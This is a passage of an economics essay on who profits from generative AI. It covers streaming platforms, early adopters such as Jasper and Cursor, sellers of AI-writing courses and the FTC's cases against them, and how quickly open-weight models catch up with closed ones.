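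Losing trust could cost platforms more. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 54% of 9,000 people surveyed in eight countries expected AI to bring more low-quality, generic music to streaming services. Among people who use such services, 41% wanted the option to filter out wholly AI-generated music, down from 45% a year earlier. In the 2025 survey, 97% of people who heard two AI songs and one real one could not tell them apart, so the objection is unlikely to rest on how the music sounds. Listeners may care who made it, or whether the service told them.

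Paul (2026), in *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’*, quotes Spotify as finding that the tracks people skipped, ignored or complained about were "consistently ones identified as slop or spam". This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Spotify uses listeners' reactions to help identify slop. A track that people skip is more likely to get the label, whether or not AI made it.

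Dissatisfied listeners can easily leave a music service, since most services carry much the same songs. Deezer helps new subscribers move their playlists from a competitor for free. In October it promised to add a switch that hides AI music from search results, plainly hoping to win customers. This competition limits how badly a music service can treat its listeners. It restrains app stores less, because their customers would have to buy a different phone to leave.

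Music services are also in a weaker position than the general case for platforms suggests, because they need the record companies. Spotify's third of revenue is close to an app store's 30%, but it has to cover the whole cost of running the service, and a few large labels could ruin Spotify by withdrawing their catalogues. The labels have good reason to object to dilution, since their artists lose what the new tracks gain. Writers of houseplant books have no such leverage over Amazon. A platform probably keeps the most when its sellers are numerous and easy to replace, and cheap production increases both their number and the ease of replacing them.

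### Chatbots as platforms

A chatbot could take the platform's place between sellers and buyers. Someone who asks one for a good houseplant guide may get a single recommendation instead of the ten the bookstore showed. Sellers who earn $3 a copy would bid for that one place as eagerly as they bid for the ten, and the chatbot's owner would get the money. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026.

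The chatbot may also write the guide itself, leaving no seller to charge. The reader then gets a guide that used to cost $4, either free or as part of a subscription. The chatbot's owner gains only if such services keep the reader using the chatbot.

This may not be easy. OpenAI's GPT Store failed, and Egan and colleagues found that subscribers had weak loyalty to any one provider. Using two chatbots is easier than using two phones, because a person can put the same question to both in a minute. A sponsored recommendation is also worth less to the user. But a chatbot that remembered years of its user's purchases and preferences would be harder to replace, and would know far more than a bookstore about what to sell.

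For now, the older platforms collect fees from the newer ones. When a customer buys a $20 chatbot subscription through an iPhone app at Apple's standard rate, Apple takes $6 a month in the first year and $3 a month after that. The chatbot's owner pays for the computing out of the rest.

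## The view that early adopters keep the profits

Some people expect the profits to go to whoever uses AI before their competitors do. An early adopter produces its work at the lower cost while customers still pay the old price, so it can profit without owning a model, a chip factory or a store.

Suppose twenty agencies write product descriptions for online shops. A description costs $100 to write, counting the writer's ordinary pay, and sells for $100, so no agency makes a profit beyond that pay. One agency starts using a chatbot, which cuts its cost to $60. The price stays at $100 because the other nineteen would lose money if they charged less. At 100 descriptions a month, the first agency makes $4,000 a month in profit until its rivals adopt the chatbot too and competition pushes the price down to $60. After that, customers keep the whole saving.

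The agency's total profit depends mainly on how long the others take. Say it spent $20,000 finding out how to use the chatbot well.

| Rivals adopt after | Profit from the lower cost | Left after the $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $12,000 | −$8,000 |
| 12 months | $48,000 | $28,000 |
| 36 months | $144,000 | $124,000 |

An agency that waits can copy what worked and avoid spending most of the $20,000, so waiting may be more profitable when the early adopter's lead is short.

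The price can also fall before everyone has adopted, because the chatbot lets each agency write more. If an agency with a chatbot can write 200 descriptions a month, ten such agencies can supply the whole market of 2,000, and the price drops when the tenth adopts. If one agency adopts each month, the first is ahead for nine months instead of nineteen. It can still make about $72,000 by charging slightly less than $100 and selling twice as many descriptions. The tenth agency, which would have made $40,000 if the price had held until all twenty had adopted, gets nothing.

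The agency's profit may fade much faster than the 20% a year that Nordhaus assumed, because its rivals can subscribe to the same chatbot in an afternoon.

### Why a head start sometimes lasts

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) sorts the benefits of being early into three groups. A pioneer may learn things that rivals cannot easily copy. It may take scarce resources, such as good locations or shelf space, before anyone else wants them. And it may win customers who then find it inconvenient to leave. The first agency could, for example, use its nine months to sign the biggest shops to three-year contracts. The paper also explains that latecomers sometimes do better because they can imitate at low cost, wait to see what customers want, and overtake a pioneer that responds slowly when the technology changes.

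Teece (1986), in *Profiting from Technological Innovation*, asked why firms that introduce a new product so often lose out to imitators. He argued that when a product is easy to copy, the profit goes to whoever owns the complementary assets, such as brands and distribution. RC Cola, a small American drinks company, sold cola in cans and a diet cola before its larger rivals. Coca-Cola and Pepsi, which already had these assets, copied both products almost at once.

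An agency that adopts a chatbot early is in a weaker position than RC Cola was, because RC Cola had a new product of its own, while the agency is using one that OpenAI or Anthropic will sell to anybody. Only the agency's other assets can protect its profit, and only if rivals can't quickly buy them. A laptop wouldn't protect it, but ten years of records on which descriptions sold the most shoes might.

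Garicano and Saa-Requejo apply similar reasoning to whole organisations. Their third thesis is that most are held back by a shortage of private data, redesigned work, and the authority and political skill to overcome resistance, not by a lack of intelligence. They imagine a tax agency that wants AI to flag suspected fraud. Existing models can already find anomalies in past files, but the agency must justify every adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a better model hardly helps with that.

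Their example of adoption without redesign is American hospitals. From 2009 the US government spent $27 billion to digitise medical records. More than a decade later, doctors were spending about half their day filling in those records and about a quarter of it with patients.

If the thesis is right, the difficulty of rebuilding an organisation also protects the firms that succeed. If a firm needs three years to reorganise its work around AI, its rivals will probably need three years too, which puts the firm in the bottom row of the table. Most rivals may not have started. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite the Stanford AI Index 2026, which found that AI agents accounted for a single-digit share of activity in nearly every business function.

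The thesis looks weakest for software, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that coding is an exception. It would also weaken if AI agents became good at reorganising firms, because rivals could then catch up faster. If Narayanan and Kapur's "digital workers" do pick up a firm's unwritten knowledge, part of the asset that protects the firm will be in a product it rents from a model provider.

### Traders

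The stock market offers a fairly clean test of how long a head start lasts, because researchers can find out when a profitable idea became public and compare what it earned before and after.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 characteristics that published studies had found to predict which stocks would do well, such as a company's size or the recent rise in its share price. For each one, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of stocks predicted to do best and selling short the fifth predicted to do worst, betting that their prices would fall. With $10,000 on each side, the average strategy made $58 a month over the years the original study covered. Between the end of the study's data and its publication, it made 26% less, or about $43. After publication, it made 58% less than in the original period, or about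 $24.

Luck can explain at most the first drop, since researchers who try enough patterns will find some that worked only by chance. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop, 32% of the original return, to traders who read the studies and acted on them. Trading volume in the stocks involved also rose after publication. Returns fell most for the strategies that had earned the most.

Still, about two-fifths of the original return remained over an average of thirteen years after publication. More of it survived in stocks that are hard to sell quickly or whose prices swing for reasons specific to the company. Investors probably can't collect all of the remaining return as profit, because these stocks cost the most to trade.

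Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, tested a trading strategy that almost anyone could try. They gave GPT-4 about 159,000 headlines from October 2021 to May 2024 and asked whether each was good or bad news for the company's share price. In their simulation, they bought the stocks with good news at the next market opening, sold short those with bad news, and closed all positions at the end of the day. Before trading costs, the strategy earned an average of 0.34% a day, and $1 grew to about $8.

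The strategy replaces nearly all its holdings every day, with an average daily turnover of 190% of the portfolio, so trading costs matter a great deal. If buying and selling a stock costs 0.2% of its value, that comes to 0.38% a day, more than the strategy earned. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could use it. Market makers, which earn their money by standing ready to buy and sell all day, had low costs long before ChatGPT.

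They also found that the strategy performed worse over time. The table shows its Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) before trading costs.

| Period | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang call this suggestive evidence that investors were using language models and so competing the profit away, though they acknowledge that changing market conditions might also explain it. The dates fit their explanation only partly. The largest drop came in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November that year, although some hedge funds were already using earlier language models. The later drop fits better, because they had posted the first version of their study in April 2023.

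Early adopters could also have earned little from the strategy. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so nobody could have followed its advice during the two best periods. By early 2024 the strategy was probably losing money for most traders. Over the whole period, a trading cost of 0.1% lowered the Sharpe ratio by about 1.7, and a similar reduction would have made the 1.22 negative. Lopez-Lira said in i3-invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage* that the basic version had probably stopped working, though it might do better in less efficient markets.

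Tests of this kind can overstate a model's ability to forecast, because its training data may include what happened to the stocks. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) replicated Lopez-Lira and Tang's main result but also found that a model's recall of past returns was enough to predict them. Lopez-Lira and Tang guarded against this by using only headlines from after September 2021, when the model's training data ended.

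More recent work is also discouraging for amateurs. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found that language models can beat the market, but not reliably on their own, and that simple questions to a chatbot produced recommendations only slightly better than chance. The models did better with verified information and human oversight, which cost more than a chatbot subscription.

### Jasper and Cursor

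Some of the earliest adopters were start-ups that built products on other companies' models. One of the first to do well was Jasper, which launched in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, with templates for writing Facebook and Google advertisements. By the end of that year its subscriptions were worth $42.5 million a year, according to Contrary Research. Sacra's *AI writing goes enterprise* describes Jasper's first customers as freelancers, many of them not native English speakers, who sold the text at a markup on sites such as Upwork and Fiverr. So Jasper's customers were also early adopters, selling text at the price it had before generative AI.

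Jasper raised $125 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Customers who had been paying Jasper $50 a month could then use ChatGPT for free, or pay $20 for the better version. Sacra adds that copycats multiplied, and that Microsoft Word, Google Docs and Grammarly, which people already used, added similar features.

Jasper cut staff in July 2023, according to Voicebot's *Jasper AI Laying Off Staff 9 Months After $125M Raise* (2023). Maginative's *Jasper Appoints New CEO and Cuts Internal Valuation as AI Growth Slows* reported that Jasper also lowered its revenue forecast for the year by at least 30% and had an implied value of about $1.2 billion. Its chief executive and chief technology officer, both founders, stepped down that September.

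The company then turned to large firms' marketing departments. Everything-PR's *Jasper AI* (2026) estimates its revenue at $75 million in 2022 and $55 million in 2024, and projects $180 million in 2026, from more than 900 corporate customers. Jasper has not confirmed these estimates. It was still in business in December 2026, when it announced that the research firm Forrester had ranked it among the leaders in software for creating marketing content (Jasper, 2026). If the estimates are about right, Jasper's two-year lead over ChatGPT did little to protect its revenue, and its recovery came from selling to companies that want more than a chatbot.

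Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, was not especially early. Microsoft's GitHub had been selling a coding assistant since 2022 when the start-up Anysphere launched Cursor in March 2023. According to 鲍, in *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, Cursor's annualised revenue passed $1 billion in 2025 and reached a reported $2.7 billion in 2026, about fifteen times Jasper's projection for the year.

Yet Cursor's gross margin was negative for a long time, and much of what it spent went to Anthropic. One Cursor employee told reporters that Cursor had once provided 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic then launched a competing product, Claude Code. Anthropic executives had privately assured Cursor's managers that Claude Code was mostly a research project, but by February 2026 it was bringing in $2.5 billion a year, about $500 million more than Cursor.

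Cursor could not wait for customers to come back. Anthropic had already cut off another coding start-up, Windsurf, from its models while Windsurf was in talks to sell itself. In January 2026 Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, told an urgent company-wide meeting that Cursor had to build its own models. The resulting model, Composer, was built from Kimi, an open-weight Chinese model, and developers liked Composer's speed and low price.

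In April 2026 Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models, secured the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, about 22 times Cursor's reported revenue. If it decided not to buy, it would owe Cursor $10 billion and a supply of computing power. Investors had valued Jasper at about 20 times its estimated 2022 revenue a month before ChatGPT appeared, so the multiple alone doesn't prove that Cursor's business will last. But the deal would also give SpaceX things Jasper never had, including millions of developers who used Cursor's editor all day and records of how they worked. Musk said that recent versions of Grok had improved markedly after training on a large amount of Cursor's data.

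Cursor's owners may therefore do extremely well, although the company had trouble earning a margin on its own product. They had an asset to sell that a model provider lacked. 钛媒体's *Cursor做到600亿美元，还是没逃出模型厂的手掌心* is gloomier, arguing that Cursor did nearly everything right, including building models and repairing its margins, and still could not escape its dependence on the model makers. Both readings seem fair. Even if its founders become very rich, a start-up that has to join a model provider to survive has not shown that companies like it can keep their profits.

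The Information's *Inside Cognition's Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* reports that revenue is also surging at Cognition, which makes the coding assistant Devin, and at several similar companies, despite competition from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the headline, though, Cognition is using up cash quickly, so it has yet to turn its growth into profit.

### Firms

Garicano and Saa-Requejo care most about adopters that are ordinary companies using AI in their existing business. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, and that share was flat.

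This is what the third thesis would predict if most companies have bought AI without changing how they work. But the twenty agencies would also report no higher profit once they all use the chatbot, because each would spend $60 to write descriptions and sell them for $60. The share could also stay flat while gains grew among the 37%. The survey figure suggests that profits from AI are not spreading, but does not show whether companies failed to save money or passed the savings on.

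For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered eleven occupations in which chatbots should matter early, including software development, marketing, teaching and office work. About 43% of the employers encouraged staff to use chatbots. Within an occupation, firms' age, size and productivity explained almost none of the variation in whether they did so. This makes the two groups easier to compare, because the encouraging employers are less likely to have simply been the better firms.

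Where employers did nothing, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7% used one every day. Where employers encouraged use, provided a company chatbot and trained their staff, the shares were 93% and 28%, and 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. This fits Garicano and Saa-Requejo's argument that the tool is worth more to organisations that prepare for it.

Humlum and Vestergaard then used government payroll records to compare workplaces that encouraged AI use with the rest, before and after ChatGPT's release. Total hours worked did not diverge, and the estimates rule out differences larger than 2%. Wage bills did not diverge either. An agency whose cost per description had fallen by 40% would either need fewer hours or produce far more in the same hours. The Danish firms didn't cut hours, so any gain must have come through more or better output. Humlum and Vestergaard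 could not check this because their data on firms' finances ended in 2022.

They suspect that firms are still in an investment phase, as happened with earlier technologies. Users reported new tasks such as checking AI output, writing usage policies and fitting chatbots into existing systems. These tasks take time now and may bring benefits later. An early adopter still working on them is in the same position as the one in the first months of the example, which has spent the $20,000 and has little to show for it.

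### Workers

Workers sell their labor, so they too might benefit from adopting AI early. An employee who finishes a day's work in seven hours instead of eight can keep the extra hour if nobody changes the workload. If the employee produces more instead, they might get a raise. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for both time savings and higher pay.

Chatbot users earned more than otherwise similar colleagues, by about 9% if their employers encouraged use and 4% if not, but Danish payroll records show that they already earned more before ChatGPT existed. After its release, their pay grew no faster than that of non-users. Any effect on earnings was smaller than 2% on average after two years. The result was the same for daily users, those who had started within a year of ChatGPT's release, and those who said they saved more than an hour a day. When Humlum and Vestergaard asked users directly, 97.7%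 said that chatbots had not affected their pay.

One reason is that the average saving was small. The previous version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), estimated it at 3% of working time, so even an employer who passed on the whole gain would have raised pay by only about 3%. Another is that the saved time mostly went back to the employer. In the 2026 version, 85% of users said they spent it on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. An employee paid by the month has no customers of their own and doesn't set the price of the work. A freelancer paid by the piece, however, keeps the saved time for as long as clients pay the old rate.

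The workers who gained were those who changed occupation. By December 2024, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation, most clearly into IT support and office work. Between November 2022 and December 2024, the earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Only about three points of that came from moving into a better-paid occupation. The rest is harder to attribute to AI, because most of the comparison group did not switch, and people often change jobs to earn more. Too few users switched to raise the average user's pay.

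Chatbots may have helped workers move into occupations such as IT support by supplying knowledge that newcomers lack. This explanation is more plausible because Humlum and Vestergaard found no such movement into teaching or accounting, which require years of formal education. But if a chatbot makes it easier to enter IT support, it does so for everyone, and the gain is likely to shrink as later newcomers compete with the first. The records showed no sign of this at the end of 2024, and no significant effect on earnings in any of the eleven occupations, but they predate coding agents such as Claude Code.

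## The view that sellers of instruction keep the profits

According to a well-known saying, merchants selling shovels, not miners, got rich in the California Gold Rush. Some people expect the same of AI. Many newcomers want to write books or run online shops with a chatbot. Most may earn little, but each may first pay somebody to teach them how, and the teacher keeps the fee even if the pupil fails.

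The saying holds up fairly well. About 90,000 people left for California in 1849, and a similar number followed the next year, according to American Heritage. In *Migrating to Riches*, Clay and Jones (2008) used the 1850 and 1852 censuses to show that miners generally gained little or nothing, while people who did other work gained a lot. Free entry would explain the miners' result, since newcomers kept arriving as long as digging looked better than staying at home.

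But "people who did other work" includes cooks and carpenters as well as shopkeepers, so the finding favours almost any job over mining, not selling shovels in particular. Those who avoided mining may also have arrived with more skill or savings. A shovel works equally well for every buyer, so chip makers resemble the Gold Rush merchant more closely than course sellers do. A course is more like a map showing where the gold lies, which raises the question of why the seller isn't digging there himself.

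### When it pays to sell a method

Suppose the tutor finds that readers spend $60,000 a year on guides to one neglected group of houseplants, and works out how to reach them. Everyone who uses the method gets an equal share of that money and has costs of $3,000 a year, mostly the value of their time. A single user would make a profit of $57,000 a year, while two users would make $27,000 each.

Teaching the method to one more person costs the tutor part of that share. A well-informed pupil would pay at most what the method will earn them. The table shows both amounts for one year.

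| People already using the method | Each clears | Tutor loses by teaching one more | Most the pupil would pay | Tutor's gain from the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $57,000 | $30,000 | $27,000 | −$3,000 |
| 2 | $27,000 | $10,000 | $17,000 | $7,000 |
| 5 | $9,000 | $2,000 | $7,000 | $5,000 |
| 9 | $3,667 | $667 | $3,000 | $2,333 |

In general, if n people share revenue R equally and each has costs of F, the tutor loses R/(n(n + 1)) by teaching one more person, and the pupil will pay up to R/(n + 1) − F. A sole user can never gain from the sale, because the same $60,000 then has to cover two sets of costs. If there are already two users, a third takes in $20,000, half from the tutor and half from the other user, and the tutor can charge the pupil up to $20,000 less the pupil's costs.

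Someone who alone knows a profitable method should keep it secret, but once a few others know it, that person should start teaching it before they do. A course on sale therefore suggests that the method is no longer secret and is already worth less to each user.

The other possibility is that the pupils expect too much because they overlook competition from one another. Suppose the tutor is still the only user, truthfully advertises an income of $57,000, and sells a $1,995 course to thirty people. The fees come to $59,850, so the tutor can give up writing guides and still be better off. The thirty pupils then share the $60,000. Each takes in $2,000, spends $3,000 on top of the $1,995 course fee, and loses $2,995.

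In a large market, a tutor's willingness to teach a method is not evidence that the method has stopped being profitable. If 1,000 people share $60 million, each clears $57,000 after costs, and one more rival costs the tutor only about $60 a year. The tutor would therefore teach for a few hundred dollars even though the method is as profitable as ever. The inference also fails where a skill takes years to learn. A concert pianist who gives lessons creates hardly any rivals, and pupils benefit even from playing moderately well. Some teachers are also paid mainly for their reputation. A consultant may give the whole method away in a book because readers who want it done properly will hire the author.

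### Paid communities for AI novelists

Fiction writers have built some of the most visible businesses that teach people to make money or produce books with AI. Future Fiction Academy sells a monthly membership with a twelve-month curriculum. The curriculum starts with the differences between kinds of chatbot and ends with software agents that produce a whole book with one click. Members also get more than 100 recorded sessions, weekly live meetings and a private discussion group. Once a month they can use a program that writes a twenty-chapter draft from a first chapter and some notes, which the academy values at $75. The academy says some members write more than twenty titles a month.

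Future Fiction Academy's *Welcome to The Accelerator* claimed that more than 11,000 authors were taking its AI coursework. The academy also says that over 80% of members stay from one month to the next. At exactly 80%, about 9% of those who joined would still be paying in the twelfth month of the curriculum, and at 90%, about 31% would. Some who leave have probably learned what they came for, and the academy tells people they can buy a single month.

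Elizabeth Ann West helped create the academy's drafting program. The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots* describes her as co-founder of a publishing house that releases only AI-generated novels, with a disclaimer on each book's Amazon page. She told The New York Times that AI books sell "just fine" if the author hides the AI, and that books with a disclaimer sell less well. A publisher who discloses AI use may therefore have more reason than most to also earn money from teaching.

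The best-known teacher in this field is a romance author who goes by Coral Hart. The New York Times profiled her in February 2026 in "The New Fabio is Claude". Aftermath's *No, AI Written Romance Novels Are Not Inevitable* quotes the profile at length and criticises it. Hart said that Claude let her produce a novel in about 45 minutes. In one year she reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names and sold roughly 50,000 copies. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses this example.

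Hart's 200 books sold an average of about 250 copies each. She says she earned six figures, which means at least $500 a book and $2 a copy. That is consistent with Kindle royalties, since a $2.99 book pays its author about $2.09. At 45 minutes each, 200 drafts take 150 hours to generate, though covers, editing and publishing take more time.

Hart's coaching business, Plot Prose, has taught more than 1,600 people to write novels with AI, according to the Times. She was also introducing a writing program at $80 to $250 a month. Depending on the price, 34 to 105 subscribers would bring in $100,000 a year, which is 2% to 7% of the people she says she has taught. She has not published what either business earns, so it isn't clear which is larger.

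Aftermath mainly objects that the Times relied on people who profit when others believe in AI novels. Hart supplied her own figures, and outsiders would struggle to check them because "Coral Hart" is a retired pen name and she would not give the newspaper her current ones. She fears that her other publishing and coaching work would suffer if readers knew about the AI. Aftermath also points out that most of Coral Hart's books have one or two stars on the review site Goodreads. These ratings are weak evidence of sales, but they matter to a pupil who hopes to build a readership.

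The fact that Hart teaches her method is only weak evidence that it has stopped working. Romance is a large market, and one more novelist would barely reduce her income. The problem comes when many pupils copy her. If all 1,600 released 200 books a year, they would add 320,000 titles and would have to sell 80 million copies to do as well as she did. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that revenue per selling book was already falling in most genres of self-published fiction.

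### The Federal Trade Commission's cases

Since 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency that polices deceptive business practices, has brought cases against companies that sold ways of making money with AI. It announced several of them together in September 2024 as "Operation AI Comply". The table lists the FTC's allegations and the results. Most of the companies settled, and no court has tested the allegations at a full trial.

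| Seller | Promise | Buyers' losses, as alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBA Machine | A "7-figure business" | More than $15.9 million | Ban on selling business opportunities; $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended |
| Ascend Ecom | Five-figure monthly income by the second year | At least $25 million | Ban; operators hand over assets |
| Click Profit | $150,000 in "guaranteed" sales | At least $14 million | Ban; operators hand over cash and property |
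| Growth Cave | Huge income | About $50 million | Ban; chief executives sell assets, including a house |
| Air AI | Substantial earnings | About $19 million | Ban; $18 million judgment, of which the operators pay $50,000 |
| Publishing.com | $1,000 to $3,000 a month | No total given | $1.5 million; no ban |

The first three ran online shops for their customers instead of teaching them how. According to Entrepreneur's *‘Passive Income’ Amazon AI ‘Scheme’ Allegedly Scammed Customers*, Click Profit charged a management fee of $45,000 to $75,000 plus $10,000 for stock, and said that an AI supercomputer picked the products. As with the tutor, a company whose computer could reliably pick winning products would do better to open the shops for itself.

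The FTC's complaint against Click Profit gives results for all the customers, which advertisements for such schemes leave out. The FTC alleged that more than a fifth of the company's Amazon stores earned nothing after Amazon's fees, and that another third had less than $2,500 in lifetime sales. By those figures, more than half of the stores sold less than a tenth of the smallest fee Click Profit charged. The FTC settled with the operators in August 2025.

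Ecommerce Empire Builders sold training for almost $2,000 and ready-made shops for up to $35,000. It advertised that clients could make $10,000 a month, a claim the FTC said the company had no evidence for. In an earlier case over shops on Amazon and Walmart, the FTC alleged that most clients lost significant amounts of money and that the two platforms routinely suspended the shops for breaking their rules. The settlement barred most of the defendants from selling either shops or coaching.

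Sellers often added AI to a business they already ran. FBA Machine had operated under another name since 2021, and its owner rebranded it in 2023, after customers had asked for refunds and sued. The FTC said Growth Cave had operated since at least 2020, and it later added what MyChesCo's *FTC Targets $50 Million Growth Cave Scam That Preyed on Aspiring Entrepreneurs* calls a "supposed AI-powered system". These cases also overrepresent the worst sellers, since the agency has no reason to sue a seller whose customers are satisfied.

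The penalties were often much smaller than the sums the operators took in. Air AI's operators took roughly $19 million, according to the FTC, but will pay only $50,000 because the FTC accepted that they could not pay more. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz notes that the FBA Machine judgment was partly suspended for the same reason, and that the operators will owe the full sum if they lied about their finances. If the operators in both cases really had so little left, they had not kept the money they collected. Growth Cave's chief executives had more left, and the FTC is making them sell a multimillion-dollar house.

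### Publishing.com

Publishing.com is the closest of these cases to the tutor's business. The brothers Christian and Rasmus Mikkelsen launched their self-publishing course in 2019 as Audio Income Academy and renamed it AI Publishing Academy in April 2023. It typically cost $1,995. The FTC's *Complaint* (2026) describes coaches then encouraging buyers to add a second program, usually priced at $9,800, that included software that wrote outlines and drafts.

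*A Company That Made $50M Selling Side Hustle Courses* (James, 2025) cites a Business Insider report that the company took in nearly $50 million in 2022, the year before the course got its AI name. That would be about 25,000 customers if each bought only the $1,995 course, or about 4,200 if each bought both programs. In a 2024 email, Christian Mikkelsen claimed that more than 200 students had used the system to quit their jobs. Even if that is true, 200 people are only about 1% to 5% of the buyers from 2022 alone.

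Another promotional email promised $1,000 to $3,000 a month for an hour's work a day. The FTC said most buyers never earned that much, and alleged in its complaint that many made no profit. It did not publish a breakdown of what buyers earned. One customer reported losing more than $49,000 on advertising alone, and another complained that nobody had mentioned how much skill in Amazon advertising it takes to get a book seen. Such buyers lost less on the course fee than on advertising, and the advertising money went to the platforms that sell the ad placements.

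The company also addressed why it was selling such a good method. In one video, Christian Mikkelsen held up a bank balance under the caption "I don't need the money".

The company's emails offered a full refund for twelve months with "no questions asked", but the terms of service allowed three days. After that, course buyers had to publish a book of at least 25,000 words, or a two-hour audiobook, to be considered for a refund. Buyers of the more expensive program had to complete six months, six coaching calls and ten workshops. The company told at least two customers that they would also owe it 5% of what their books earned.

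More than 200 video testimonials on the website supported the earnings claims. Some came from employees or people connected to them, and the company did not disclose this until after December 2024. It also ran a testimonial contest with a $10,000 grand prize, and sometimes refunded customers only if they gave a positive testimonial.

Publishing.com settled for $1.5 million, about 3% of what it reportedly took in 2022. The final order lets the company keep selling courses, but the FTC now requires a reasonable basis for any claim about earnings, and each violation can cost up to $53,088.

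### Free lessons and chatbots that teach

Anyone can become a teacher, so the profits from teaching should attract newcomers just as the profits from houseplant guides do. A chatbot that writes the guide can also draft a course about writing guides in an afternoon. Storey Time's *We just hit #1 on Skool*, a newsletter by a man who teaches advertising copywriting, counts more than 220 copywriting communities on Skool, a site that hosts paid and free groups. It counts over 30,000 communities in the site's "Money" category.

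The smaller groups earn little. Alexander and Caelum run *AI Marketing for Storytellers*, a Skool group that offers authors workflows and marketing strategies for $35 a month. Their page listed 18 members. If all of them pay, the two teachers share $630 a month.

Prices seem to have fallen far below $1,995. Fistbump Media's *AI-Powered Author Lab Membership* costs $29 a month, or $348 a year, for teaching sessions and writing tools. Community Hunter, a review site, lists Story Hacker AI, which includes licensed courses by the late novelist David Farland, at $67 a month. It asks whether that is worth paying when cheaper or free alternatives exist.

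People who offer free lessons want something other than a fee. Microsoft (2025) explains how to plan and write a novel with Copilot, its free chatbot, and gains if more people use it. Nate Herkelman runs a free group for people learning to automate work with AI and, according to *Learn With Nate Herkelman*, also teaches on YouTube. Future Fiction Academy now has a free membership that includes some courses. A chatbot goes further than any of these because it can answer pupils' questions about their own drafts at any hour.

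Course sellers have noticed that AI threatens their business. The notes to an episode of Barry's podcast for online creators list this threat among its topics, followed by memberships and how to price them so that people renew. It is hard to charge for information that people can get free from a chatbot. Regular meetings, other people's company and feedback from someone with a record of selling books are harder to replace, but they take up the teacher's time, so most of what the teacher earns from them is ordinary pay rather than rent.

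But free lessons do not always drive out expensive ones. Publishing.com's free training videos ended with an offer for the $1,995 course. A beginner can't easily tell a good course from a bad one before paying, so sellers may compete on advertisements and testimonials instead of price. Publishing.com spent millions of dollars on advertising, mostly on sites such as Facebook and YouTube. When sellers compete this way, the advertising platform collects much of the profit, as the bookstore does when authors bid for places in its list.

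The fees also depend on a steady supply of beginners. When a rush ends, teachers lose that income unless they have another subject ready. Publishing.com managed to switch once, from audiobooks to AI.

### Useful training and false promises

A lesson can be worth its price even if everyone else takes it too. If all authors learn to edit a chatbot's draft well, readers get better books, and each author saves the time that learning this alone would have taken. But a lesson in finding a neglected market becomes less valuable as more people take it, so its price should depend on the number of pupils, which sellers seldom reveal.

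Employers have more reason than beginners to check that training works, because they see the results across many workers. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish results suggest that training can change how people work without raising their pay.

Future Fiction Academy promises a finished novel within three months. Members can easily tell whether they have one, but the 30-day refund period ends before the three months are up. A promise of $1,000 a month is much harder to judge in advance, because earnings depend on readers, rivals and the price of advertising. The fairest evidence for it would be the typical earnings of everyone who bought the course, including those who gave up, after subtracting the fee and advertising. By January 2025, Publishing.com's website offered to help people publish "books that sell", with an asterisk. According to James, the asterisk led to a note deep in the page saying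 that the company did not guarantee any financial gain.

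## How quickly a lead in AI models is copied

Whether users or model providers gain more from AI depends largely on how long a provider's lead lasts. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and, until a cheaper model matches it, takes in $1 billion a month more than it costs to run. If a cheap equivalent appears after three months and that income stops at once, the provider breaks even. If the equivalent appears after six months, the provider makes a $3 billion profit.

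The cheap equivalent is often an open-weight model, which any company with enough processors can run. A closed model runs only on the computers of its maker and the maker's chosen partners.

### Three months or six

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by comparing each open-weight model with the first closed model on public sale that scored at least as high on an index of AI ability.

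| Open-weight model | Maker | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The lag grows daily until somebody releases a better open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was 93 days behind, with a score of 337 against 368 for the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. In the example, a 93-day lead brings in about $3.1 billion, which barely covers the cost of training, and a 177-day lead brings in $5.8 billion. A provider's lead therefore lasts about twice as long with customers who refuse to use Chinese models.

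Other measures give similar figures. The research group Epoch AI's own index puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. For closed models, that length doubles about every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, finds that the length doubles every 3.9 months for open models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Mozilla says the gap resets with every round of releases.

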